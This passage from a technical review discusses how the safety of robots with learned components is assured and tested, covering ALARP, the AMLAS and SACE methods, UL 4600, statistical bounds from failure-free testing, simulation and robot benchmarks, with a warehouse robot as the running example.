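The report summarises expert opinion. Abeywickrama and colleagues don't say how many people held each view, and they removed the names of the bodies from the answers, so a robot maker can't tell whether a particular request came from the nuclear regulator or the Environment Agency. The report is useful for anticipating what an assessor might ask, but it provides no evidence that robots have fewer accidents when their makers satisfy these requests.

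The participants wanted makers to follow recognised standards where possible, but listed the availability and suitability of standards and benchmarks among the main challenges. The rail group said the lack of standards and benchmarks for autonomous robots complicates approval. For risk management, the participants expected a systematic hazard analysis, a comparison of several designs and proof that the organisation has processes for finding and reducing risks. They wanted this evidence from early in the design, when changing the robot is still cheap.

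They also asked for tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent. For the aisle robot, a team could crash the computer that runs the learned controller, or make the controller command full speed towards a dummy, and check that the scanner still stops the platform. The nuclear inspection robot would probably fail such a test, because its monitor shared a lidar and a computer with its navigation software.

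Participants wanted evidence that operators can intervene when needed, and the nuclear group also wanted the assurance case to specify how the robot handles failures without an operator. Both requests are reasonable because people can't react quickly enough to some failures. If a remote operator takes five seconds to notice a problem and press stop, the aisle robot travels 7.5 metres at full speed before the command arrives. The operator can rescue a robot stuck in a doorway, but the integrator shouldn't rely on the operator to prevent a collision.

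### As low as reasonably practicable

British assessors judge such evidence against a duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An employer has to take a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Some risks are too high to tolerate in normal circumstances, however much it would cost to reduce them.

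Suppose the aisle robot has a one in 2,000 chance each year of seriously injuring someone at the blind corner. A fixed sensor there would cost £400 a year and prevent 90% of these injuries. If the employer values preventing a serious injury at £300,000, the benefit is £300,000 × 0.9 ÷ 2,000, or £135 a year. In an ordinary investment decision, the employer would reject the sensor because it costs about three times the benefit. Under ALARP, the employer would probably have to install it, since a cost three times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate, although the law sets no fixed multiple.

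Anderson and Dennis explain that employers in the nuclear industry normally show that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) by following established standards and "relevant good practice", and use cost-benefit analysis only where these are inappropriate. This approach is difficult to apply to learned components such as person detectors, because there is little established practice for them. The employer then has to rely on cost-benefit analysis, which requires the probability of an injury, and nobody knows that probability.

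The duty also requires the employer to compare alternatives, which the nuclear industry calls optioneering. The options can include not using an autonomous robot. Anderson and Dennis note that the comparison may include the long-term benefits of trying a prototype, even if it isn't the best choice for the immediate task. This makes sense for a robot that could later keep people out of radioactive rooms, but a warehouse operator would have trouble justifying extra risk to workers on the same grounds.

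The workshop participants added that the amount of evidence should be proportionate to the complexity of the robot's function. The nuclear group suggested limiting safety claims to the autonomous parts and using proven technology elsewhere. Anderson and Dennis likewise argue that autonomy doesn't always call for new protective measures. For their pond robot, they assumed that a collision would expose someone to less than 2 millisieverts of radiation, and the robot's contact switches could deal with such a collision. When a safety function depends on software, British nuclear practice calls for evidence that the developers worked to a high standard and for independent checks of the finished software on the hardware that will run it.

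### AMLAS, a method for learned components

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), provides a six-stage method for working out what to write about a neural network, which ALARP and proportionality do not specify. The University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022) refers to version 1.1 of the guidance. Paterson and colleagues describe the method again in a 2025 journal paper, with more detailed checks at deployment, and the table follows that paper.

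| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the learned component | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of checking them |
| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements and their justification; separate data for development, internal tests and verification |
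| 4. Learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | The trained model; a log of design decisions; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Verification results; a justification of the data |
| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the hardware | A log of assumptions; results of checking the hardware and testing the installed model |

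At the end of each stage, the developer fills in an argument pattern, which is a template for part of the component's safety case. Together, the completed patterns form the full safety case. After a failure at one stage, the developer may have to return to an earlier one. For example, if the aisle robot's detector fails in low sun at stage 5, the developer may need more pictures at stage 3 or a better requirement at stage 2.

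Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a detector for stop signs in a self-driving car. At stage 1 they require it to detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, to report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames, and to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. At stage 2 they turn these into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which is a common score for object detectors that combines misses, false alarms and position errors. The detector has to reach this score across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damage. Their list of levels gives 1,728 combinations, and at stage 3 the developer needs data for every one that could occur.

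Combining three requirements into one score is a weak point, because a detector could miss more signs and still keep the same score if it raised fewer false alarms. Paterson and colleagues ask the developer to show that the chosen threshold satisfies the original requirements, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. For the aisle robot, a separate limit on missed people would be safer than any combined score.

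At stage 5, AMLAS keeps the verification data from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to it. The people who collect this data should deliberately include hard cases, such as workers in dark overalls kneeling against the light. At stage 6, the team repeats the tests on the robot's own computer, because developers often have to compress a network to run it on small hardware, and the compressed version may miss people that the original detected.

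AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which people label the training data and training ends before release. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to systems that learn by trial and error, and this extension would better suit a legged robot's balance controller. Paterson and colleagues exclude generative models such as large language models, so a developer who used AMLAS for a vision-language-action model would have to go beyond the published method.

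A robot that keeps learning at work is even harder to assure. The consultancy Adelard points out in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the ONR, that a developer would have to show that every possible change in the robot's behaviour is safe, which it considers infeasible in most cases.

### Arguing about the whole robot

AMLAS starts from the safety requirements of the whole system. If the integrator sets the permitted miss rate too high, the developer can complete all six stages and still deliver a dangerous detector. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is a companion method that covers the system around the component. The first edition appeared in July 2022, and version 1.1, issued on 27 July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage.

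SACE has eight stages. The developer first defines the operating domain and then identifies hazardous scenarios, including those caused by the robot's own decisions. The third stage produces a safe operating concept, which for the aisle robot might include a speed of 0.75 metres per second at the blind corner. In the next three stages, the developer derives detailed safety requirements, justifies the design and deals with hazardous failures. The last two cover operation outside the intended domain and verification of the finished robot.

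In the penultimate stage, the developer has to argue that the robot is safe both inside and outside its operating domain, which many cases fail to do. For example, an aisle floor may get wet if someone leaves the loading door open in the rain. Evidence from a dry floor doesn't cover this situation, so the integrator needs evidence that the robot recognises the change, can slow down or stop without skidding, and won't resume normal driving too early.

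SACE leaves others to define "sufficiently safe", and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the tolerable risk may differ between an autonomous system and an equivalent conventional one. SACE also does not cover managing safety after release or the extra risks of several robots working together. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE's principles to railway systems that are still at the concept stage.

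The standard UL 4600 requires a safety case. Its first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2020), used light road vehicles as its example and gave long lists of prompts on topics the developer has to address. The developer decides how to build the vehicle but has to argue that it is safe. For example, a prompt about people in unusual postures would leave the developer free to use cameras, lidar or a fence, as long as the safety case covered someone lying on the ground.

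The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is the most recent. Its main addition is self-driving trucks, as described in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard assumes that no human supervises the driving. UL also mentions uses in mining, agriculture and maintenance, and expects later standards to adapt UL 4600 to particular products. According to the first edition, many of its prompts apply to other ground vehicles, but it does not try to cover those vehicles fully. An integrator could therefore use the prompts to check the aisle robot's driving, but would have to add others for the arm, the gripper and falling boxes.

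### A case for cloakroom robots

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts the AMLAS assurance method to a swarm of small robots that collect, store and return jackets at public events with 50 to 10,000 visitors. The swarm's overall behaviour emerges as the robots react to one another, so a group could block an exit even if each robot works as designed.

Some requirements concern individual robots. Each must weigh less than 3 kilograms, carry less than 2 kilograms, and stay below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a visitor. Within 2 metres of a trained worker, the limit is 0.5 metres per second. At that speed, a fully loaded robot has a kinetic energy of about 0.6 joules, compared with 340 for the aisle robot. Other requirements apply to the swarm. For example, no more than a tenth of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at once, and one trained person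 may monitor between 5 and 20 of them.

A safety expert reviewed the requirements, and the team checked all of them in simulation except the requirement to operate only where people carry devices that reveal their location to the robots. This is a serious gap, because the robots can't slow down for visitors unless they know where the visitors are. A visitor who left the device in a jacket pocket would hand it over with the jacket at the counter, and the robots would lose track of that visitor. The simulation also copied a laboratory measuring 4 by 4 metres, so it provides little evidence about how the robots would behave in a crowd of thousands. The case lists its requirements and tests separately, so a reviewer who compares them can find both gaps.

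### Criticisms and replies

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) summarises four common criticisms. Engineers have little guidance on how to build a good argument, and they tend to look for evidence that confirms the argument they have made. Assurance cases work only where the regulatory culture supports them, and they express confidence and uncertainty poorly. AMLAS and SACE supply some of the missing guidance, but the other three problems remain.

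Integrators tend to look for confirmation because they write the case to get the robot approved. In the small case above, an integrator who wanted approval had a strong incentive to assume that misses are independent. One remedy is to pay someone else to search for defeaters and to publish the doubts with the answers. The independent checks in British nuclear practice serve a similar purpose.

Such checks depend on the reviewer's skill. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because they are very hard to write adequately or review effectively. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete AMLAS case for a car's pedestrian detector and reports that the process produces 34 items of evidence. A reviewer of the equivalent case for the aisle robot would need to know enough statistics to question the three pictures and enough about the warehouse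 to ask about winter sun, and few regulators employ many people who can do both.

There is little evidence that assurance cases make systems safer. Paterson and colleagues cite published applications in healthcare, cars and a satellite system for detecting wildfires as signs that engineers can use AMLAS. They are still evaluating how well it produces a clear safety case, and a clear case would not in itself show that accidents are less frequent. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) conclude in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* that gaps remain before AI-based systems can reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear settings as an open problem. The best argument for assurance cases at present is that, where no standard fits, they put in writing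 a judgement that nobody could otherwise check.

The cost of assurance cases is the easiest criticism to answer. In their workshop report, Abeywickrama and colleagues propose reference assurance cases, which are accepted examples that developers adapt to their own robots. These could save time, help developers cover the important topics and give regulators a familiar format. But Paterson and colleagues point out that a reused argument can be wrong for the new system. An integrator who copied the wheeled robot's case for the legged version might keep the claim that cutting the power makes the robot safe, even though a legged robot can fall when it loses power.

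An assurance case also goes out of date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that keeping cases up to date is mostly manual, costly and prone to error. The paper proposes linking each claim to its evidence so that software can identify which claims a change affects. Its example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store, slows down when the dose rate passes one threshold and halts when it passes a higher one. When engineers change the mathematical model of the robot's risks and check it again, software rewrites the corresponding part of the argument.

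They also plan to update the case while the robot is working. A monitor would reopen a claim if an assumption failed or if a confidence score fell below a set value, such as 0.95. So far they have built only the design stage, and engineers still have to link some of the results by hand. The score would also need careful justification, because a monitor can track only assumptions that someone thought to write down.

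People can reopen a claim without any such software. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. Its use in clinics revealed hazards the designers had not identified, which prompted a review of the hazard analysis. For the aisle robot, the trigger might be a report that the platform stopped late for someone kneeling by the rack. The integrator could then limit the platform's speed to 0.75 metres per second until the team finds out why it stopped late.

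## How much testing would prove a robot safe

The assurance case for the person detector needs evidence that the detector misses at most one crouching worker in 375,000. The most direct evidence would be a long series of encounters in which it misses nobody. A short calculation gives the number of encounters required, and for most safety claims it is more than an integrator can feasibly run.

### From clean trials to a failure rate

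Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result has no influence on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives n × p ≈ 3, or

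p ≈ 3/n

If the real failure probability were higher than 3/n, n trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

Fifty trials without a failure therefore support only an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate. A robot that fails in one trial out of twenty on average would still pass all fifty about 8% of the time.

The rule also works for hours of operation. If each hour consists of K short trials, such as camera images, each with a chance p of failure, the chance of t hours without a failure is (1 − p)^(Kt). This is almost exactly e^(−λt), where λ = K × p is the failure rate per hour. Setting it to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/t.

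| Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed at 95% confidence | One robot running day and night | 1,000 robots running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ (upper limit for grade d) | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ (upper limit for grade e) | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |

To be proven safe by testing, the person detector would need to handle about 1.1 million encounters with people without a failure. At three encounters per eight-hour shift, that takes about 3 million hours of operation. An integrator with three robots, each working one shift a day, would need about 340 years to finish the test.

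One miss during testing raises the required number of encounters from 3/p to about 4.7/p, or almost 1.8 million. If the engineers then change the detector, for example by retraining it to correct the miss, the count starts again from zero.

### What a clean record takes for granted

Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, sets out the conditions under which such figures are valid. These conditions are strict, and a working robot can easily break all of them.

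The trials have to be independent. 1,000 encounters with one tester in one afternoon count for far fewer than 1,000 independent trials. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, make a claim dangerously optimistic.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. If a supplier retrained the aisle robot's network every month, even 1,000 robots running day and night would collect only 730,000 hours between updates, which supports a bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Because each update restarts the count, the fleet would never show that it meets the limit for grade d.

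Test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. Ladkin describes a developer who was sure a piece of software did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Similarly, a robot that moves from a warehouse with small windows to one with skylights could turn out to depend on light.

Finally, someone has to notice every failure. If the detector misses a worker but the platform happens to pass half a metre away, the log may show an hour without failures. The log also needs to distinguish false alarms from missed people. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that records without this detail can lead assessors to make over-optimistic claims even when they try to be cautious.

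### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before robots learned from data. Two papers from 1993 explain why testing could not confirm the reliability required of that software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A test of one copy would run for over a million years, on average, before the first failure, and a test of 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

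A possible shortcut is to fix each error as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes. But the 23rd error would be so rare that testers would wait about 340,000 years for it to appear.

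*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in real test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to expose frequent faults early, so each later fix removes less risk. A fix can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removes.

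They show that if a system has run for t hours without failing, an observer with no other knowledge should give it only even odds of running for another t hours without failing. If the aisle robot has run for a year without failing, such an observer should give it an even chance of failing in the next year.

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same formula to traffic deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need 12.5 years. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) points out that 10,000 cars would need six weeks, but a company would then have a very large fleet on the road before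 knowing whether it was safe.

Measuring the death rate is harder still. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because its precision depends on the number of deaths recorded. At the death rate of human drivers, recording that many would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Crashes and injuries are far more frequent than deaths, so a few million miles can support claims about them. A robot operator could likewise get results much sooner by counting late stops instead of broken legs, but would then have to argue that fewer late stops mean fewer broken legs.

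### Giving credit for what engineers already know

The 3/n rule treats a carefully engineered robot and a hastily built one alike. Bayesian inference can account for the difference through a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which the assessor updates with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution, and when a test produces no failures, the unjustified parts can determine the answer.

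In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the robot meets its engineering goal. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the assessor then considers every prior consistent with that statement and reports the worst result.

Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding limit, L. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above L. After t clean hours, the assessor's confidence that the robot meets the limit is at least

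θe^(−εt) / [θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−Lt)]

Suppose the aisle robot has a goal of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour and a limit of 10⁻⁶. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the robot meets the goal needs about 830,000 failure-free hours to become 95% confident that it meets the limit, instead of 3 million. An assessor who starts only 10% confident needs 5.7 million. The method reduces testing only if the prior confidence is above about 56%.

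*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) finds the same pattern for cars. Strong prior confidence cuts RAND's figure of 275 million miles to 69 million, while weak prior confidence raises it to 476 million. In RAND's calculation, 95% confidence means that cars that were too dangerous would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record, whereas in the paper's Bayesian calculation it means a 95% probability that the cars are safe enough, given the evidence.

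An earlier version of this work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), considers an example closer to industrial robots: vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, where one failure in 1,000 miles might be acceptable. If the operator is 90% confident before testing that the vehicles meet a goal ten times stricter, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are needed, compared with about 3,000 under the 3/n rule.

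The saving depends on what justifies the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem could justify it, if engineers can verify that subsystem by conventional means. The aisle robot has such a subsystem if a laser scanner stops the platform. If the robot relies on the camera network alone, there is little to justify a high figure, so the method helps least with the camera network, even though that is the component where help is most needed.

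An update can cancel the reduction in required test miles. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, far more than the old version did, because the 90% prior confidence applied to the old version, while the new one is supported only by the weaker claim that it is no worse.

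The same problem arises when the surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that moves from winter to summer operation, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence adds less and less. An operator who moves a robot to a second warehouse would benefit from its old records but would still need to test it there.

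*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, when test runs may not be independent and the prior evidence is weak, more runs without failure can lower an assessor's conservative confidence. One possible explanation is that an unreliable robot whose failures come in clusters could also produce a long record without failures.

### How researchers test learned robots

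Research on learned robot controllers, called policies, uses far fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual number for manipulation tasks at 10 to 60, often with no report of whether the comparisons are statistically valid. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating policies automatically, lists the 95% confidence interval for every possible score in ten trials. A policy that succeeds in five of the ten could have a true success rate from 24% to 76%, and one that succeeds in all ten could still have a true failure rate as high as 28%. According to *RoboLab* (2026), which describes a simulated test suite, for a policy that succeeds half the time, 100 trials narrow the margin to about 10 percentage points either way.

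Some teams do better. A group at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 trials on hardware and 200 in simulation for each task, policy and condition, according to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). The evaluators don't know which policy they are watching, and the order is random. The group warns of a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". Its 50 hardware trials are good practice for comparing policies, but even if none failed, they would support only the 6% bound on the failure rate.

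A sequential test needs fewer trials because the tester checks the results after each one and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Gao and colleagues describe one that compares two policies in 10 to 50 trials and reduces the number needed by up to 32%. Graded scores save more trials, because recording how far the robot got gives more information than recording a pass or fail. In one case in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, researchers needed 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish a difference between two policies, but only 18 with a continuous score.

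Early stopping can reject a dangerous robot quickly, because its failures soon appear, but it can't reduce the number of failure-free trials needed to show that a robot is safe. If robots fail with probability p in each trial, a test that accepted them after fewer than 3/p failure-free trials would pass more than 5% of them.

Researchers also have to choose the right unit to count. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which simulates factory tasks, lets a robot do a series of jobs in one run without resetting the scene between them. A box that the robot leaves crooked in one job can spoil the next, so the number of runs matters more than the number of jobs. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends counting objects when the claim concerns unfamiliar ones. If a robot grasps 20 new boxes 50 times each, the sample size is 20, even though the robot made 1,000 grasps.

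### Simulation and the search for rare failures

A simulator can run a million encounters in the time a warehouse provides a few hundred. Ullrich and colleagues note that it can also produce dangerous scenes without endangering anyone. But how closely its results match the real robot's remains uncertain. *Beyond Binary Success* describes the gap between simulation and reality as an obstacle to rigorous comparison, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) treats real-world trials as the gold standard.

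A team can measure how often the simulator and the aisle robot agree by running the same scenes in both. If they give the same result in 47 of 50 scenes, the true rate of disagreement lies between about 2% and 16%. Even if they agreed in all 50, the robot could fail in up to 6% of the scenes that it passes in simulation. A million clean simulated encounters would therefore not establish a miss rate of one in 375,000 for the real robot. The team would also have to show that dangerous disagreements are equally rare, which takes as many real encounters as before.

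In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is now about the test equipment and the oracle, the program or person that decides whether each result was correct. Simulation gives stronger evidence when it finds a failure than when it finds none. If the simulated detector misses someone kneeling in low sun and the team reproduces the miss in the real aisle, the defect is real even if the simulator is imperfect.

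Importance sampling makes such searches more efficient by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting the results for the oversampling. Suppose low sun is present in 1% of encounters and the detector misses people only then. The overall miss rate stays below one in 375,000 if the detector misses fewer than one worker in 3,750 in low sun. About 11,000 low-sun encounters without a miss would support this, a hundredth of the number needed if low sun were tested only as often as it occurs.

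The saving assumes that the detector never misses anyone in ordinary light and that low sun is present in only 1% of encounters. If the true figure is 3%, the same tests support a miss rate no lower than one in 125,000. Salako and Muhammad point out that such methods typically require detailed data or a validated model. The methods also work best for dangers that someone has already thought of.

### Letting the fleet grow in stages

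*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale deployment can resolve the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty is too great to justify large-scale deployment. The paper proposes basing the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, sound engineering, safety culture and feedback from use. A related method, which Salako and Muhammad call confidence bootstrapping, starts with limited use and extends it as the record of operation without incidents grows.

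The 3/n rule shows how cautious the stages have to be. If ten robots run day and night for a year without a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the true rate were that high, 100 robots would have about 30 dangerous failures in the following year, and 20 robots would have about six. Adding robots slowly limits the harm from a wrong decision, but people near the early robots still bear a risk that nobody has measured.

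The aisle robot can avoid much of this risk. The integrator can let a laser scanner stop the platform while the detector runs alongside it, with no control over the brakes, and record the detector's output. But once the scanner has stopped the platform, engineers have to reconstruct whether the detector would have reacted in time. Salako and Muhammad caution that such reconstructions depend on a model and may not be definitive.

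No number of failure-free hours can establish that next year's encounters will resemble last year's, that the log is complete or that the prior confidence was justified. The integrator has to argue for these assumptions in the assurance case, where a reviewer can challenge them. Littlewood and Strigini reject a single numerical limit for all systems, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers have the resources to gather. Where the evidence falls short, they see choosing a less strict requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

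Sometimes the integrator can avoid that decision by claiming less for the detector. If the detector only adds caution to the scanner's stop, it may be worth having even if it misses one worker in 100, and 300 independent encounters without a miss would support that figure.

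## Benchmarks for robot performance and safety

A benchmark makes different suppliers' results comparable by setting common test conditions. Without one, two suppliers could each report that their person detector missed nobody in 300 encounters, even if one detector were far worse than the other. One supplier might have tested with people standing in good light, and the other with people kneeling with the sun behind them.

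### What a score leaves open

A benchmark produces a score, a standard can set the score a product must reach, and a certificate confirms that the product reaches it. Suppose a fixed test measures how far a loaded platform travels after a stop command at full speed, and the aisle robot scores 0.9 metres. A buyer can compare this with a competing robot that needs 1.2 metres, but whether 0.9 metres is safe depends on the aisle and on a limit that somebody has to set and justify.

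Winfield and Studley argue that benchmarks complement and underpin formal standards. They also quote a definition in which a benchmark usually represents a good level of performance. That assumption is risky for robots with learned controllers, because a robot can lead a ranking and still be unfit for work. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 30 learned controllers on a range of handling tasks, and the best succeeded in fewer than one attempt in ten.

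Regulators lack a common test, as participants at the Manchester workshop heard. One assurance case might report a detector's average precision on the supplier's own images, while another reports misses per thousand encounters in a warehouse. An assessor can't rank the two robots from these figures, and there is no agreed threshold for accepting either one.

### Physical tests of arms, wheels and legs

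Engineers have agreed on ways to measure robots' mechanical abilities, and most of these tests work equally well on robots with learned components.

| Test | What it measures | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9283 | How closely an industrial arm reaches a commanded position or follows a commanded path | Placing boxes in a rack |
| ISO 18646 | How well service robots drive, navigate and handle objects, including how they stop and avoid obstacles | A version of the aisle robot for supermarkets |
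| NIST courses, several of which ASTM publishes as test methods | Whether a robot can cross rough ground, climb stairs, open doors and manipulate objects | The legged version that carries boxes upstairs |
| ISO/TR 23482-1 | Safety properties that ISO 13482 requires of personal care robots, such as stability | A version for care homes |

Under ISO 9283, a robot arm moves to the same commanded position 30 times while an instrument records where it stops. The accuracy error is the distance from the commanded position to the average of the 30 stops. Repeatability measures the scatter, and equals the mean distance of the stops from that average plus three standard deviations of those distances. If an arm stops on average 2 millimetres to the left of the commanded position, and the stops lie a mean of 0.05 millimetres from their average with a standard deviation of 0.02, the accuracy error is 2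 millimetres and the repeatability is 0.11 millimetres. An engineer can remove most of the accuracy error by shifting the commanded position, but this doesn't reduce the scatter.

The test does not check whether the commanded position is correct. On the aisle robot, a network computes that position from camera images. If its output is a position on the wrong shelf, an arm with excellent repeatability will still place every box there to within a tenth of a millimetre.

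NIST builds the individual tests in its courses out of wood so that other laboratories can copy them cheaply. One suite, Access Buildings, combines rough terrain, steps, stairs, doors and a labyrinth of hallways, with dexterity and mapping tasks along the way. Of the four, ISO/TR 23482-1 is the most closely connected to certification, because it supplies test methods for requirements already in a safety standard.

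Competitions also provide benchmarks. RoboCup, which began in 1997 with robot football, now has leagues for robots in homes, workplaces and rescue operations. RockIn, an EU competition, scored complete tasks and single functions separately, an approach the European Robotics League later adopted. If the aisle robot delivers 90% of its boxes, separate scores for grasping, driving and placing help the team find the cause of the failures and decide which skill to improve.

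Scoring individual functions matters even more for safety. A robot with a poor person detector could deliver every box in a task benchmark if nobody walked through the test area. The white paper *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) proposes scoring reusable functions, such as object detection, on correctness and on other properties such as speed, stability over time and usefulness to the complete task.

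### Current scores on robot tasks

The RoboDojo benchmark has 42 tasks in simulation and 18 on real two-armed robots of three types. The simulated tasks cover five skills: coping with changed scenes, precision, long sequences of steps, memory, and instructions that were not in the training data. A controller gets 50 attempts at each task, and its overall result is the average across the five skills.

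*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model given no robot-specific training for the test, on the simulated tasks. At each turn, the model used camera images to choose where the arms should move next, and ordinary software calculated the joint movements. The model ranked first among 43 entries in September 2026. The table compares it with DM0.5, then the best controller trained for robots, and with experts who operated the simulated robot by remote control.

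| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 64.0% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 74.3% |
| New instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 79.8% |
| Average success rate | 22.5% | 19.3% | 76.0% |

The comparison is slightly uneven because GPT-6 Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, and the other controllers did not. But performance has improved rapidly. The highest average in July was 8.8%, and GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored only 0.9% in the same September tests.

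Real robots are harder to control than simulated ones. In July, the best of ten controllers succeeded in 12.8% of 180 attempts at the physical tasks, while human operators succeeded every time.

A success rate gives little information about safety because it counts all failures alike. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block in one task and missed an object on a moving conveyor in another. Both count as failures, but only the first could have hurt someone standing beside a real tower. When Zhang and colleagues tried the model on physical robots, unsafe actions damaged equipment, which success rates do not measure.

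### Tests of whether a model notices danger

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind has developed a series of safety benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the first version, which tested models with questions about images and written scenes and measured how often their answers matched human judgements of what is safe.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the ASIMOV benchmark. The researchers started with accident descriptions collected by about 100 American hospitals, including one of a three-year-old who had put a pill from a grandmother's pill case in their mouth. AI models turned these descriptions into new scenarios and videos, and five people labelled each one. A separate set of images tests whether a model respects a particular robot's physical limits, such as a maximum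 load of 10 kilograms per arm.

| Part | Size | What the model has to do | Results in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenarios | Name the likeliest injury and judge whether a proposed action would prevent it | The three leading models averaged 92.3% on the injury; the best reached about 74% on the action |
| Video | 287 clips | Find the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56% of clips |
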